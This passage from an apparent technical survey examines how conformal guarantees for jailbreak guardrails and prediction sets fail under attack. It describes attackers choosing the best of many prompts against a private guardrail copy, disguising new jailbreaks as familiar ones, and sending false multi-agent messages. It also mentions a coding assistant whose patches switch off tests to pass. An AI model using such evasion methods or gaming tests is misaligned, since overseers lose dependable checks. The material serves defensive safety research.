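The coverage guarantee can fail even if the attacker draws every prompt from the calibration distribution. Suppose the attacker draws 60 prompts, runs them through a private copy of the guardrail and sends only the one that scores highest. Each of the 60 is exchangeable with the calibration cases, but the selected prompt is not. If each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the selected prompt passes with probability about 95%. The operator sees only one attempt, so limiting attempts per user would not help.

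A persistent attacker makes many attempts against the deployed system. If each attempt is a fresh draw from the calibration distribution, the ranking argument holds for each one. But the bound applies to each attempt separately, and the attacker needs only one to succeed. If the attacker changes each attempt in response to the last refusal, the later attempts depend on the threshold, and the ranking argument fails for them.

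### Whole conversations as cases

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) makes the best case for a guarantee against attackers. Its method defends against multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a person starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards a harmful one.

After each turn, the guardrail scores the conversation so far, before the user sees the model's latest response. A low score indicates danger, as in the example above, and the guardrail ends the conversation as soon as the score is at or below a threshold. The calibration set contains only malicious conversations, each labelled with the point at which the model first gave an unsafe response. The developer chooses a target γ for the share of attacks to block, then picks the least cautious threshold that would have stopped at least γ(n + 1) of the n calibration conversations in time. With 416 conversations and γ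 = 0.95, the threshold must stop at least 397 of them, so at most 19 of these attacks may succeed.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least γ, the next malicious conversation ends before the user sees an unsafe response. Zhang and colleagues prove it as a special case of conformal risk control.

The turns of a conversation are not exchangeable, since an attacker builds each one on the last. However, the theorem requires only that whole conversations be exchangeable. Zhang and colleagues describe how to achieve this by drawing an attacker at random from a finite pool and asking her to break the model as best she can. She may change her approach at every turn. A developer could do the same by randomly hiring red teams, who are paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

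Because the guardrail acts only by ending the conversation, until the final turn the attacker sees exactly what she would have seen without it, and the conversation unfolds as it would have during calibration. If the guardrail instead refused single messages and let the conversation continue, she could react to refusals that never occurred in the calibration data. She can still start a new conversation, knowing where the last one ended, and the theorem does not cover what she does with that knowledge.

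The assumption is therefore about how teams are recruited, which a developer controls. But real attackers don't come from the pool of red teams for hire, and they may have more time, different skills and methods that they share online. The theorem bounds the success rate of the next team from the pool. Whether outsiders do about as well is an empirical question that can't be settled with any calibration set. Any red-team exercise has this gap, though, and a bound for a clearly stated population is more useful than a success rate that isn't tied to any population.

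### Testing Conf-Guard

Zhang and colleagues generated most of their conversations by having one language model attack another, using 13 published strategies across ten topics. They also had a model reply to prompts written by human red-teamers. For each source of attacks, they tested one responder with its normal safety training and one instructed to comply more readily. This gave six datasets, which they combined with several existing jailbreak classifiers and two versions of the task to make 78 configurations. They found no violation of the guarantee in any configuration.

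As with the factuality filters, the calibration and test cases came from the same pool, so the agreement mainly confirms the mathematics. The labels add some uncertainty because the language models labelled their own conversations. Three people checked a tenth of the jailbreak conversations in three datasets and disagreed with 4.5% of the labels, a rate nearly as large as a 5% error level.

The guarantee also held with calibration sets of only 15 conversations, which is encouraging because malicious conversations are expensive to collect. But by the ranking argument, with only 15 attacks, any target above 15/16, or 93.75%, would force the guardrail to stop every conversation at the start. At a 90% target, the threshold must stop all 15 attacks. Even then, if there are no ties, about 3.5% of such calibration sets would leave a true block rate below 80%.

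The guardrail also ends some people's harmless conversations. The table shows how many attacks succeeded when Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the guardrail ended 5% of benign conversations. For each dataset, they first used separate data to choose the best-performing version of the score.

| Source of attacks | Normal responder | More compliant responder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini models | 10.1% | 12.5% |
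| GPT models | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Human red-teamers | 19.8% | 47.2% |

These success rates do not violate the guarantee, because such a lenient threshold guarantees little. For human attacks on the more compliant responder, the target was to block only 44.5%, and the guardrail blocked 52.8%. Accepting more false refusals lowers the success rates, but slowly. With the same score and 15% of benign conversations ended, 19.1% of human attacks on the compliant responder still succeeded, as did 10.5% of those on the normal one. To block 95% of human attacks, a developer would have to end even more benign conversations. These figures are rough because the human test sets had fewer than 90 attacks each, but the gap between human and automated attacks is large.

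### Attack types missing from the calibration set

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately broke exchangeability by calibrating on ten of the 13 strategies and testing on the other three, using one of the Gemini datasets. The guarantee held in most cases, but it failed, for example, at some targets when the score relied on Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that reads only the user's prompts.

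This is some evidence that a good score can carry over to unfamiliar attacks. But the test is fairly mild, because the same model wrote the attacks on both sides of the split and all 13 strategies were already public. People who invent new jailbreaks often design them to get past current defences. Zhang and colleagues list the constant development of new techniques as a main limitation of their work.

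A guarantee may lapse when a new type of attack appears, so a developer would want to know when one has. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal p-values to detect this. It defines a source as an attack method applied to a particular model, and tests whether any known source could explain a stream of recent attack prompts.

For each incoming prompt, the detector takes the model's internal representation, a list of numbers the model computes while processing the text, and measures its distance from the centre of each known source. The p-value for a source is, apart from a small correction, the share of that source's calibration prompts that lie at least as far from its centre. A prompt from one known source usually has a low p-value for the others, so a low p-value for one source is not alarming. The detector therefore averages −log p over the last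 ten prompts for each source and takes the smallest average. It raises an alarm only if this number stays high for three steps in a row, which means that even the best-fitting known source is a poor match for the recent prompts.

Qian and colleagues held out each of eleven attack methods in turn and tested the detector on streams of 1,000 prompts that switched to the unseen method halfway through. It flagged 45.8% of these switches, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream flagged 64.8%. There were no false alarms in 1,835 streams from a single known source, and fewer than 1% of streams that switched between two known sources triggered one.

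Whether the detector noticed an unseen method depended almost entirely on that method's distance from the nearest known source, with a correlation of 0.98 between distance and detection rate across the eleven methods. Qian and colleagues also prove that if a new source produces the same distribution of p-values as a known one, no detector that uses only these p-values can tell them apart. An attacker could exploit this by making new attacks resemble old ones in the model's internal representation. The guardrail may use a different score, so an attack that looks familiar to the detector can still get past the guardrail more often than before.

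*Conformal Blindness* (2026) also shows that monitoring conformal p-values can miss a drastic change in the data. Exchangeability implies that these p-values are uniform, meaning that they spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they can remain uniform when exchangeability fails. If the p-values come from the same score as the prediction sets and are computed for the correct answers, uniformity still means that average coverage is on target, because a set misses the correct answer exactly when that answer's p-value is at most α. However, coverage for a particular group may have collapsed while coverage elsewhere rose enough to offset the drop.

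The alarm is useful even without a bound on missed attacks. In a replay of recorded streams, Qian and colleagues added the detectors to two existing guardrails and applied stricter review to every prompt that followed an alarm. The share of otherwise successful attacks that the system stopped rose from 39.7% to as much as 49.7% for one guardrail, and from 30.4% to as much as 40.0% for the other. These figures assume that the review always prevents the harmful response. The systems also sent an extra 8% to 16% of the prompts in these streams for review.

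The first detector bases each decision on the last 12 prompts, so after a switch to a new source, the old one still affects the result until 12 new prompts have arrived. An attacker who needs only one success may get it before the detector raises an alarm. Detection also gets worse when an attacker mixes unseen methods with known ones.

### Pressure from other agents

An attacker can also break a guarantee without changing the input it was meant to cover. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, studied systems in which several language models see one another's answers before giving their own. They calibrated prediction sets for multiple-choice questions with each model answering alone. They then showed the models the same kinds of question along with six invented one-line messages from other agents, all asserting the same wrong answer.

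In tests of four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two question sets, coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9% when invented agents all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage stayed above 93% when the agents disagreed with one another or all gave the correct answer.

The ranking argument requires the same fixed function to score every case. If a case is a question with its correct answer, the function isn't fixed, because the messages change the probability that the model gives to that answer. If the case also includes the messages, the function is fixed, but the new cases contain messages unlike anything in the calibration set, so they are not exchangeable with it. Either way, a model calibrated on its own has no coverage guarantee when others send it messages.

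Coverage was much worse for some questions than the average suggests. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor by averaging their probabilities, then looked at questions whose correct answers only just made it into the prediction sets. The messages lowered coverage for this group from 87.3% to 47.4%, while coverage over all questions was 75.7% with the messages. Under the theorem against exact conditional coverage, some groups can have low coverage even when the data are exchangeable, but this group's coverage was close to the 90% target before the attack.

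Identifying that exact group requires the correct answers, which an attacker may not have. Hu and Su therefore tried three ways of choosing targets without them. In each, the attacker picked a tenth of the questions:

- An attacker who could see the system's confidence picked the questions it was least sure about. Coverage on them fell by 40.2 percentage points, from 92.2% to 51.9%.
- An attacker who could see only the prediction sets picked the questions with the largest sets, and coverage fell by 37.9 points.
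- An attacker with no access to the system used another model's confidence as a guide, and coverage fell by 36.4 points.

Attacking a random tenth of the questions reduced coverage on those questions by only 14.3 points. In the first case, coverage over all questions fell from 90.1% to 86.0%, so an operator who watched the average might take the change for ordinary variation. The invented messages still had to assert a wrong answer, but choosing one takes little knowledge, since a random guess among four options is wrong three times in four.

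Some systems use prediction sets to decide when to act without a person. Hu and Su tested a published rule under which the system acts when the set contains a single answer and otherwise passes the question to a human. Among questions where the messages had changed the system's top answer from right to wrong, the combined predictor acted alone on a wrong answer in 12.1%. The figure was 71.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, even though it was the largest model tested and the most confident when it answered alone.

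The effect varied widely between models. When each had its own threshold, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B, although Gemma's coverage of its own borderline questions still fell to 70.6%. All of these models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may be harder to sway. A sensible developer would also calibrate with other agents present if the system will run that way. The calibration data would then include ordinary discussion, but not examples of agents that all lie together.

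### Why reweighting failed

In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to preserve coverage when the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct answers does not. Their method weights each calibration case by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its input in deployment divided by the probability of that input in the calibration data. If hard questions become twice as common, each hard calibration question counts double.

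In Hu and Su's experiment, the mix of questions did not change, so every likelihood ratio was 1 and reweighting left the threshold unchanged. Knowing which questions the attacker would pick would not have helped either, because nothing in a question itself determines whether it is under attack.

Treating the messages as part of the input makes the change detectable but creates two new problems. First, reweighting only changes how much existing calibration cases count. If none of those cases contains a unanimous false report, no set of weights can show how the model scores answers after reading one. Collecting such cases would solve this, but Hu and Su identify a second, deeper problem. A likelihood ratio compares two fixed distributions, and an attacker can change the messages after seeing the defender's estimate of that ratio. Hu and Su conclude that the defender faces a worst-case problem,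 which no reweighting can solve.

### What recalibration costs

Recalibrating on questions that included the false messages restored average coverage to 90.0% and raised coverage of the borderline group from 47.4% to 83.9%. The theorem predicts this, since the calibration and test cases were exchangeable again.

The new threshold achieved this by admitting far more answers. The minimum probability the predictor had to give an answer for it to enter the set fell from 0.103 to 0.009, and the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Sets rarely contained just one answer, so the system acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6% before the attack, and sent the rest to a human.

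Most of that drop came from the attack. Even with the old threshold, the system acted alone on only 9.2% of the attacked questions, because the false messages left it uncertain between answers. Recalibration then removed most of the remaining cases in which it acted alone. Because the attack had misled the models, their prediction sets had to be large to be valid. Recalibration restores the guarantee, but an attacker who wanted to make the system useless would still have succeeded.

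Recalibration also requires the defender to know what the attack will look like and which questions it will affect. If defenders could recognise the attacked questions, they could discard the false messages. Otherwise, they must use the cautious threshold for every question, including those nobody has attacked. Lowering α has a similar drawback. At a 95% target, coverage under attack was 86.4%. At a 99% target, coverage did not collapse, but the sets were so large that they excluded almost nothing.

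### Certified prompts and repeated attempts

Even when an attack satisfies every condition of the theorem, repetition can defeat the purpose of the bound. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 14th attempt and reaches 95.4% by the 60th. To keep the chance of any success in 60 attempts below 5%, the guardrail would have to limit each attempt's chance of success to about 0.085%. Split conformal prediction needs about 1,170 calibration attacks to enforce an error level that low, and even then the threshold must block all of them.

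Real attempts are rarely independent, so the average success rate alone does not determine how likely an attacker is to succeed after repeated attempts. If the 5% arises because one attacker in twenty has a method that always works and the others have no working method, the share of attackers who have succeeded is still 5% after 60 attempts. But an attacker might instead try 20 different methods, knowing that exactly one gets past the guardrail but not which one. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of success when considered by itself, but the attacker is certain to succeed by the 20th.

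*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) measures how repetition affects guardrails that have a statistical certificate. The guardrail is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to reply "block" or "allow". Many commercial models do not reveal a numerical score, so the developer has no threshold to adjust and has to change the instructions instead. The method searches for instructions that let through as many harmless inputs as possible while keeping the share of attacks missed below a chosen α.

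Jawad and colleagues describe two ways to choose among candidates without voiding the guarantee. In the simpler one, they write 20 candidates in advance and compute a Clopper–Pearson upper limit for each, strict enough that all 20 limits hold together with 90% confidence. The second, called CRISP, writes new candidates in response to earlier results and preserves the guarantee by tightly restricting what the search can learn from the certification data. A developer can impose that restriction on a search program, but has much less control over what outsiders learn by probing the finished guardrail.

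The certificate performed well when its assumptions held. Jawad and colleagues redrew one dataset 50 times, using prompt injections, which are hidden instructions placed in text that a model will read. At α = 0.20, CRISP certified a guardrail in 49 of the 50 draws, and all 49 stayed within the bound on new test data. At α = 0.30, all 50 draws produced a certified guardrail that stayed within the bound. They state that a change in the mix of attacks can invalidate the certificate and that it does not cover adaptive attackers.

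They still tested repeated attempts, which the guarantee does not cover. They took 30 attacks on the same dataset, prepared many reworded or altered versions of each, and counted an attack as successful if the guardrail allowed any of the first N versions. Against guardrails with instructions from two ordinary optimisation methods, which aim for high average accuracy, the success rate reached 80% by 40 versions for one method and by 100 for the other. The strictest certified guardrail (α = 0.10) let through at most 7% of the attacks after 100 versions.

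That result is much better than the formula for independent attempts predicts. The certified guardrail missed about 2% of attacks on single attempts. If each of 100 versions had an independent 2% chance of getting through, about 87% of the attacks would have succeeded. Instead, the guardrail blocked all 100 versions of at least 28 of the 30 attacks, so the attacker gained little by rewording. One of the ordinary guardrails missed 37% of single attempts. If attempts at that rate had been independent, the share of attacks that succeeded would have exceeded 80% by the fourth version instead of the 40th.

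The attacks in this test were still weaker than those a determined attacker could make, because Jawad and colleagues used the same prepared versions against every guardrail and did not adapt them after a refusal. With only 30 attacks, two successes are also compatible with a true success rate of nearly 20%. The strict guardrail resisted attacks but also blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

A developer can bound the risk from attackers who repeat and adapt their attempts by counting each attacker's whole campaign as one case. The developer fixes the guardrail and its threshold, then draws attackers at random from a stated population and gives each the same budget, such as 60 attempts. The attackers may study every refusal and change their methods. If they work independently of one another, their campaigns are independent draws, and a Clopper–Pearson limit applies to the share of campaigns with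 at least one success. The developer must fix the threshold first because attackers who adapt to a threshold cannot supply the data for choosing it. The limit holds only for the population and budget tested, so it does not cover attackers outside that population or campaigns of 600 attempts.

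## Guarantees that survive a stated attack or change

A developer can keep exchangeability by counting each attacker's whole campaign as one case. Some methods instead replace exchangeability with an assumption about how the inputs in use may differ from the calibration inputs. Some of these assume that an attacker can alter each input only slightly, and others assume that the developer knows how the distribution has changed, or at least by how much. Online methods assume nothing about the inputs but need someone to report every error.

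### Small alterations to an input

Attackers can make an image classifier fail by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. The altered images are not exchangeable with the calibration images, so ordinary prediction sets can miss the correct label far more often than α. Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee against an attacker who can move each input by at most a distance r, called the radius. This is usually the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's colour values.

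1. Calibrate on unaltered inputs as usual, which gives a threshold q.
2. When an input arrives, compute for each candidate answer a lower limit on its score at any input within distance r.
3. Keep every answer whose lower limit is at or below q.

Suppose the attacker has changed x into x′. Since x lies within distance r of x′, the lower limit computed at x′ is no higher than the score at x. So if the ordinary set for x contains the correct answer, the enlarged set for x′ does too. The ordinary set for x contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, because x is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, so the enlarged set for x′ also contains it with at least that probability.

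This argument works for every x′ within the radius, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model, the threshold and the correct answer. The bound is worst-case over alterations and average-case over original inputs. It no longer holds if the attacker also chooses which image to alter, for example by trying 60 images and sending the hardest.

Step 2 is difficult because nobody can check every input within the radius. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses networks built so that moving the input by r changes any score by at most L × r, for a known constant L. The set can then be enlarged just by raising the threshold by L × r. If q is 0.60 and the attacker can shift scores by at most 0.05, the new threshold is 0.65. A correct label that scored 0.58 on the original image can reach at most 0.63, so it stays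 in the set.

In a test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels, the method produced sets averaging 111 labels at a radius of 0.02 and a 90% target. The correct label was in 97.4% of the sets. A rival method returned all 1,000 labels at the same radius. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a radius of 0.02 lets an attacker change one colour value in one pixel by about 5 levels out of 255. Sets of 111 labels are large for protection against such a small change.

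A developer can instead keep the ordinary prediction sets and calculate how far their coverage could fall under attack. Massena and colleagues prove a bound on this that holds for all attack radii at once, at a chosen confidence level. The bound requires labelled cases that are not in the calibration set. They also found an overfitting error in an earlier guarantee of this type, and a later paper had repeated the same error.

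### A guarantee from one noisy copy

Randomised smoothing provides the limits for step 2 without any knowledge of the network's structure. The developer adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each input before the model sees it. Two inputs that lie close together produce noisy copies that largely overlap, so the model can't treat them very differently on average. If the correct answer enters the set with probability β when noise is added to the original input, then after an alteration of size r it still enters with probability at least

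Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Earlier methods needed around 10,000 noisy copies of each input to estimate such limits well. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced this to about 150 for small images. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) then reduced it to one.

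The method adds an independent draw of noise to each calibration input and each new input. The noisy cases are still exchangeable, so ordinary calibration gives average coverage of at least 1 − α on noisy copies of unaltered inputs. The probability β varies between inputs, but the limit above is a convex function of β, so its average over inputs is at least its value at the average β. Coverage after the attack is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ). The developer can make up for the loss by calibrating to a stricter target. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, guaranteeing 90% coverage under attack requires calibrating to about 96.3%.

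The table shows results for a 90% coverage target on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. Coverage exceeds 90% because the test images were unaltered.

| Radius | CIFAR-10 coverage | Labels per set (of 10) | ImageNet coverage | Labels per set (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 92.1% | 2.7 | 92.1% | 14 |
| 0.25 | 96.6% | 3.7 | 96.4% | 34 |
| 0.50 | 99.0% | 5.3 | 98.9% | 98 |
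| 0.75 | 100% | 10 | 99.8% | 275 |

A radius of 0.50 lets an attacker change every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2 levels out of 255. At a radius of 0.75, the CIFAR-10 prediction sets contain every label because the calibration set is too small. The stricter coverage target at that radius is about 99.7%, which requires roughly 370 calibration images, but each run used only about 205.

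At radii up to 0.25, the ImageNet sets contain far fewer than the 111 labels that Massena and colleagues needed at 0.02, but the networks and the guarantees differ. The single-sample method guarantees coverage under attack only on average over the noise, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that an attacker could break this guarantee if the noise were fixed. An attacker who can resubmit an altered image also gets a new noise draw each time, and may need only one that makes the set miss the true label.

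### What a radius means for language

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness certificates can give a false sense of security. A certificate covers only the kind of distance it was computed for. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels out of 255 is hard to see, but it moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, far beyond any radius in the table. A small rotation can also fall outside the radius.

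An ordinary robustness certificate shows only that the model would give the same answer to nearby inputs. That answer may be wrong, and the input may already be the attacker's altered version. Robust conformal prediction avoids part of this problem because it is calibrated using correct answers, so its guarantee is about the correct answer. It still can't detect whether someone has altered a given input.

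Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection can improve security, but worry that users will take the word "guarantee" at face value and neglect other defences. Partial protection does seem better than none for systems whose attackers can make only small alterations. That argument is much weaker for a chatbot, whose users can type anything.

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in colour. The number of words changed is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, because inserting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. A radius counted in words would have to be 20 to include every 20-word paraphrase of a 20-word request, but it would then include every other 20-word text too. The enlarged set would have to allow for all of them and would exclude almost nothing.

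Distances between a model's internal representations of texts might track meaning better, but an attacker doesn't have to stay close to an earlier request. The attacker can make an entirely new request, or leave the question alone and add false messages around it, as in Hu and Su's experiment. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) also observe that guarantees for small perturbations don't naturally apply to prompt attacks. Another obstacle is technical. Massena and colleagues note that networks built on attention, as most language models are, generally have no finite constant L.

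A radius makes sense for text when something outside the model limits how much an attacker can change. For example, a filter might scan a fixed form in which an outsider can change only a few characters.

### Reweighting for a known change

A change in the distribution of inputs need not involve an attacker. If the developer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, weighted conformal prediction can restore coverage. This is the reweighting method of Tibshirani and colleagues, from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). It gives case i the weight

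pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ₊₁)),

where w(x) is the likelihood ratio of input x. The threshold is the smallest score such that the calibration cases at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − α.

The proof uses the ranking argument with unequal probabilities. If we know the n + 1 cases but not their order, case i is the new one with probability pᵢ instead of 1/(n + 1). *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) gives the formal condition, weighted exchangeability, which requires the joint density to be the product of the cases' individual weights and a factor that doesn't depend on their order.

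Suppose a calibration set has 800 easy questions and 199 hard ones, about a fifth of the total, but half the questions in deployment are hard. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for easy questions and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for hard ones. Suppose also that the highest scores all belong to hard questions. At a 90% target, the ordinary threshold leaves 99 hard questions above it, so the system misses about half the hard questions, or a quarter of all questions in deployment. When the new question is hard, the weighted threshold leaves only 39 above it, so the system misses about a fifth of the hard questions, or a tenth of all questions in deployment, which meets the target.

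*JAWS* (2022) states that the method also assumes the calibration source could produce any input that appears in deployment. The developer has to know the likelihood ratio or estimate it accurately. Estimation needs only unlabelled inputs from deployment, and *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* reports correct coverage with estimated ratios in a low-dimensional example. Prompts are high-dimensional, which makes their ratios much harder to estimate.

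Large ratios also make the sets uninformative. If 999 calibration cases have weights that average 1 and a new input has a ratio above 111, the calibration cases have less than 90% of the total weight, so the method must return every possible answer to guarantee 90% coverage. When the system's own choices cause the change, a developer can keep the ratios small by limiting how far the system's policy moves.

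### A change of bounded size

Sometimes a developer can bound the size of a change without knowing its form. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give the same event. If the calibration cases come from P and the new case comes from Q, at distance d from P, then the new case's miss rate is at most α + d, because moving from P to Q can raise the probability of a miss by at most d.

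In an earlier example, a guardrail's miss rate rose from 5% to 14.5% when a tenth of attacks used a new method that always worked. The new mixture of attacks is within a distance of 0.1 from the old one, so the bound on the miss rate is 15%, close to the actual 14.5%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, extend the idea to cases that drift over time. The developer chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case, giving more weight to cases that probably resemble the next one. If the cases are independent, coverage is at least

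1 − α − 2 Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of case i and that of the new case, and w̃ᵢ is wᵢ divided by one plus the sum of all the weights.

The developer must fix these weights in advance but doesn't need to know a likelihood ratio. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the full guarantee holds. By contrast, reweighting by a likelihood ratio can lose coverage when the ratios are wrong, even if the distribution hasn't changed.

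One choice is to multiply a calibration case's weight by 0.99 for each step back in time. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per case, coverage falls by at most 2 percentage points. After an abrupt change, coverage falls by at most 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of calibration cases collected since the change. This limit is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 after 300. The weights add up to only about 99 cases, and adapting faster would lower that total and make the threshold noisier.

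Barber and colleagues tested this weighting on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a 90% coverage target. The ordinary method covered 85.2% and the weighted version 89.0%. When they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so drift in the data had caused the shortfall.

Comparing the distributions of scores instead of whole cases can often tighten the bound, because changes in the inputs that don't affect the scores no longer loosen it. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) also replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. It gives an example in which the older bound cannot guarantee 90% coverage at any error level, but the new one can.

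These guarantees don't help when d is large. Suppose an adaptive attacker can rewrite any prompt until it passes a guardrail that misses 5% of calibration attacks. The probability that an attack passes rises from 5% to 100%, so d is at least 0.95, and the bound allows a miss rate of 100%. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for cases that don't resemble earlier ones.

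The loss is added to α, so it matters most when α is very small. With α = 0.001 and d = 0.01, the bound on the miss rate is α + d = 1.1%, eleven times the target. Claiming a very low failure rate therefore requires ruling out even very small changes, and past data can't establish how much attackers will change next month.

### Correcting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the cases arise. Their method adjusts a working error level αₜ after each case:

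αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. The working level falls after a miss, which makes later sets larger, and rises slightly after a hit, which makes them smaller.

The proof takes only a few lines. If αₜ falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer, so it can't miss and αₜ must rise. If αₜ goes above 1, the method returns an empty set, so it must miss and αₜ falls. No single step is larger than γ, so αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

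αT₊₁ = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses),

where αT₊₁ on the left is the working level after all T cases. Since that level is bounded, the number of misses can't move far from α × T. Gibbs and Candès conclude that the observed miss rate differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT), which shrinks to zero as T grows.

With the paper's step size of 0.005 and α = α₁ = 0.1, the same equation shows that the number of misses never exceeds a tenth of the cases by more than 21. This holds for any sequence, including one chosen by an attacker who knows everything about the system.

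Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on forecasts of stock market volatility. They show results for four of twelve stocks, chosen because a fixed error level clearly failed on them. The adaptive method kept coverage near 90% over two-year windows, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The method requires prompt feedback on whether each interval was right, which is available in this kind of forecasting.

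*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of cases. The misses can all fall where they do the most harm. Suppose every tenth case is dangerous, and the correct answer scores above the threshold in those cases and below it in all others. Coverage is then 90% overall, but every dangerous case is a miss.

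| Case | Type | Working level αₜ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 0.1000 | Covered |
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.1005 | Covered |
| 3 to 9 | Ordinary | 0.1010 to 0.1040 | Covered |
| 10 | Dangerous | 0.1045 | Missed |
| 11 | Ordinary | 0.1000 | Covered |

Nine hits together raise the working level by 0.0045, and one miss lowers it by the same amount, so the cycle can repeat indefinitely. After 1,000 cases, the miss rate is exactly 10%, and the system has missed all 100 dangerous cases.

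An attacker can also use a run of easy cases to make a long run of misses possible. If 900 easy cases in a row are all covered, the working level climbs to 0.55. The attacker can then cause more than 120 misses in a row before the method starts returning every answer, and the long-run bound holds throughout.

The method also depends on someone noticing each error. A successful jailbreak may go unreported, and the operator would then record it as a hit. The working level rises when it should fall, so the system becomes less cautious as undetected failures accumulate. If nobody reports a miss, the level reaches 1 after 1,800 cases and the sets become empty.

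Even when reports are perfect, the correction comes after the harm. It helps only if the operator survives the error and has enough later cases to bring the average back to its target. That is usually true after a bad volatility forecast, but not after an irreversible failure.

### Certificates for a specified set of conversations

Wang and colleagues instead specify a distribution of attacks and estimate the probability that a model fails on it. They argue that any language model will produce a catastrophic response somewhere in a large enough space of conversations. A worst-case test would therefore fail every model and couldn't show which is safer.

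They started with 68 harmful goals from an existing benchmark, 28 involving chemical or biological harm and 40 involving cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote related but less openly harmful questions, and the researchers kept 100. They linked questions with similar meanings to form a network, then defined four ways to draw a conversation from it:

- pick questions at random, sometimes adding a jailbreak prompt;
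- follow links between related questions;
- follow links to a final question close to the harmful goal;
- move towards the goal when the model answers a question and away from it when the model refuses.

For each goal and each way of drawing conversations, they sampled 50 conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether any response achieved the harmful goal. They computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful response. The samples are independent by construction, so the interval is valid for the distribution of conversations they sampled from, without any assumption about the model.

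For cybercrime goals and random questions with jailbreaks, the median interval was 72.1% to 93.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.8% to 20.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude did worse when the conversation adapted to refusals, with a median interval of 19.5% to 46.7%. The certified rate therefore depends heavily on which distribution the tester specifies, even with the same goals and questions.

The certificates also revealed risks that simpler tests understated. Wang and colleagues compared the certificates with the share of single questions that drew a harmful response from DeepSeek-R1. In 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and distribution, the certified lower limit exceeded that share by more than 5 percentage points. The researchers call this comparison rough because the tests covered different conversations.

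Each certificate applies to one model version and one distribution built from 100 questions. It doesn't cover an attacker who writes other questions or searches for the conversations that work best. The distribution that responds to refusals adapts only by a fixed rule. The results also depend on GPT-4o's judgements. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so up to about 14 of the 272 intervals for each model could be expected to miss it.

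An interval with a lower limit of 72% is strong evidence of danger, because any attacker could draw conversations in the same way and succeed about that often. A low upper limit is much weaker evidence of safety, because attackers don't have to use the tester's distribution. With 50 samples, the upper limit also can't go below 7.1%, even if the model gives no harmful responses.

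## What optimization does to an average-case bound

A failure rate can rise sharply without any attacker. Suppose a coding assistant writes one patch per request, and the developer finds that one patch in 10,000 passes the project's tests by switching them off. The developer then has the assistant write 1,000 patches per request and submit the one that an automatic grader scores highest. The model, users and requests stay the same, but if the grader gives its top scores to patches that switch off the tests, the share of submitted patches that do so rises from 0.01% to about 9.5%.

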